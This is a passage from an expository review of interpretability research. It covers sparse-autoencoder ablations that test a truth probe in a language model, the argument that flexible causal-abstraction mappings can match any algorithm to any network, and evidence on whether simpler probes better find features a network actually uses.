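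To find out what, they used a sparse autoencoder that splits the layer's activations into 16,384 components, each with its own vector. They ranked the components first by how closely each one's vector lines up with the probe's weight vector, then by how much a tiny change in the component would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 100 components in the two rankings had 12 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200. Two random lists of 100 would share less than one component on average.

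The researchers then removed sets of components and counted how many answers changed:

| Components removed | Size of the set | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 23 | 10.5% |
| High in the probe's ranking only | 23 | 5.9% |
| Random | 23 | 1.0% |
| High in both rankings, new statements | 28 | 12.2% |
| High in the probe's ranking only, new statements | 28 | 8.5% |
| Random, new statements | 28 | 1.0% |
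| High in both rankings | 54 | 26.9% |

The 26.9% is not comparable with the 5.9% because it comes from a larger set of components. With sets of equal size, the shared components changed nearly twice as many answers as those that only the probe favoured, though the advantage was smaller on new statements. The components that only the probe favoured still changed many more answers than random ones, so they have some relevance to the model.

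The weak overlap partly reflects how the researchers interpreted the probe. A component can align perfectly with the probe's weight vector but rarely be active. Removing the 16 best-aligned components changed 6.1% of answers, while removing 16 chosen by combining alignment with activity changed 17.6%. Removing 16 shared components changed 12.1% of answers, even though removing the best-aligned ones took away more than twice as much of the activations' length (13.9%). The size of the disturbance therefore does not explain why the best-aligned components had so little effect.

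It is less clear that the model was using truth. Of 90 answers that changed in one test, 86 went from "True" to "False". This is partly because the model had initially answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements, but "True" answers were still more likely to change (12%) than "False" ones (4%). The shared components may therefore push the model towards the word "True" without reflecting whether a statement is correct. The experiment also covered only one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

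### When the causal test is too flexible

Intervening might seem to make a probe's expressivity unimportant, since a real change in behaviour is the proof. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show that the problem returns. They study causal abstraction, an approach in which researchers propose an algorithm and test whether a network carries it out. Suppose that the algorithm finds the subject's number and then chooses the verb. The test works as follows:

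1. A mapping converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the subject's number. The mapping has to be reversible.
2. The researcher runs the network on "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinet", and copies the number coordinates from the second sentence into the first.
3. The reversed mapping turns the altered coordinates back into activations, and the network continues from there.
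4. If the network now predicts "are" for the first sentence, it has behaved as the algorithm would.

The score is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. Researchers train the mapping, usually a linear one, to maximize this score.

Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a restriction, and under fairly mild conditions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations, as in Pimentel and colleagues' argument about information. Another is that every possible answer can result from some set of activations in each layer. Under these conditions, the altered coordinates can identify both sentences. An unrestricted mapping can then carry out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does, by working out the algorithm's answer and selecting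 activations that produce it.

Their experiments show that such mappings can also be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The language model Pythia-410M begins to learn this task only after about 3,000 steps of training. A mapping with eight nonlinear layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Mappings with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later in training. Linear mappings came close only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

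Sutter and colleagues measured their scores on examples held out from training, so overfitting does not explain the perfect results on untrained models. One could still reply that their proof relies on an extreme form of overfitting. They concede that the proof constructs the mapping from perfect knowledge of the network and does not guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data. A better reply is to treat the untrained model as a control and distrust any mapping that succeeds on it. Sutter and colleagues mention that Arora and colleagues had already adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to causal tests in 2024.

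Another reply is to keep the model's answers out of the fitting. Elazar and colleagues fitted their classifiers only to labels such as part of speech, then looked at what happened to BERT's predictions. Their classifiers were not trained to change the predictions in a particular way, whereas the mapping in a causal abstraction test is. This separation makes success less trivial, but a restriction is still needed because a sufficiently flexible edit could alter many other features along with the target. Canby and colleagues' selectivity score measures these unintended changes.

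None of these replies settles how flexible a mapping should be. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because linear mappings may miss features that a network stores nonlinearly, while more flexible mappings can make the test meaningless.

### Do simpler probes find more of what the network uses?

Ivanova and colleagues mention a suspicion that simpler probes are better at finding features with a causal role. Results published since 2021 support only parts of it.

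Complex mappings are more prone to false positives than linear ones, at least when researchers fit them to the behaviour they want to explain. The best evidence comes from untrained language models that could not do the task. Eight-layer mappings still produced near-perfect scores in these models, while linear mappings did not.

Canby and colleagues found that switching grammatical number with linear classifiers was the most reliable method in BERT's last three layers, but methods based on multilayer decoders were more reliable in layers 1 to 9. A likely reason is that the last layers must represent number in a form that the final step can use, while the earlier layers are followed by many nonlinear steps. A researcher who used only linear probes might therefore miss or distort a feature that BERT uses in its middle layers.

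Using a simple probe also does not guarantee that the network uses what the probe finds. Elazar and colleagues decoded phrase boundaries with linear classifiers, and the EEG study also used linear decoders, including for the 199 cases without evidence of use. Ravichander and colleagues could not separate needed from unneeded information by making the decoder smaller, because even their smallest decoder found the random letter.

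None of these studies directly compares how often simple and complex probes find features that a network uses. Canby and colleagues measured how cleanly each method changes a feature already known to matter for the task, and Sutter and colleagues compared mappings trained on the networks' answers. Ravichander and colleagues' letter strings would suit a direct test, because the first letter is necessary for the task and the random "c" is not. Researchers could fit probes of several sizes to both features, use each probe to edit the activations by the same amount, and count how often the edits change the network's answers.
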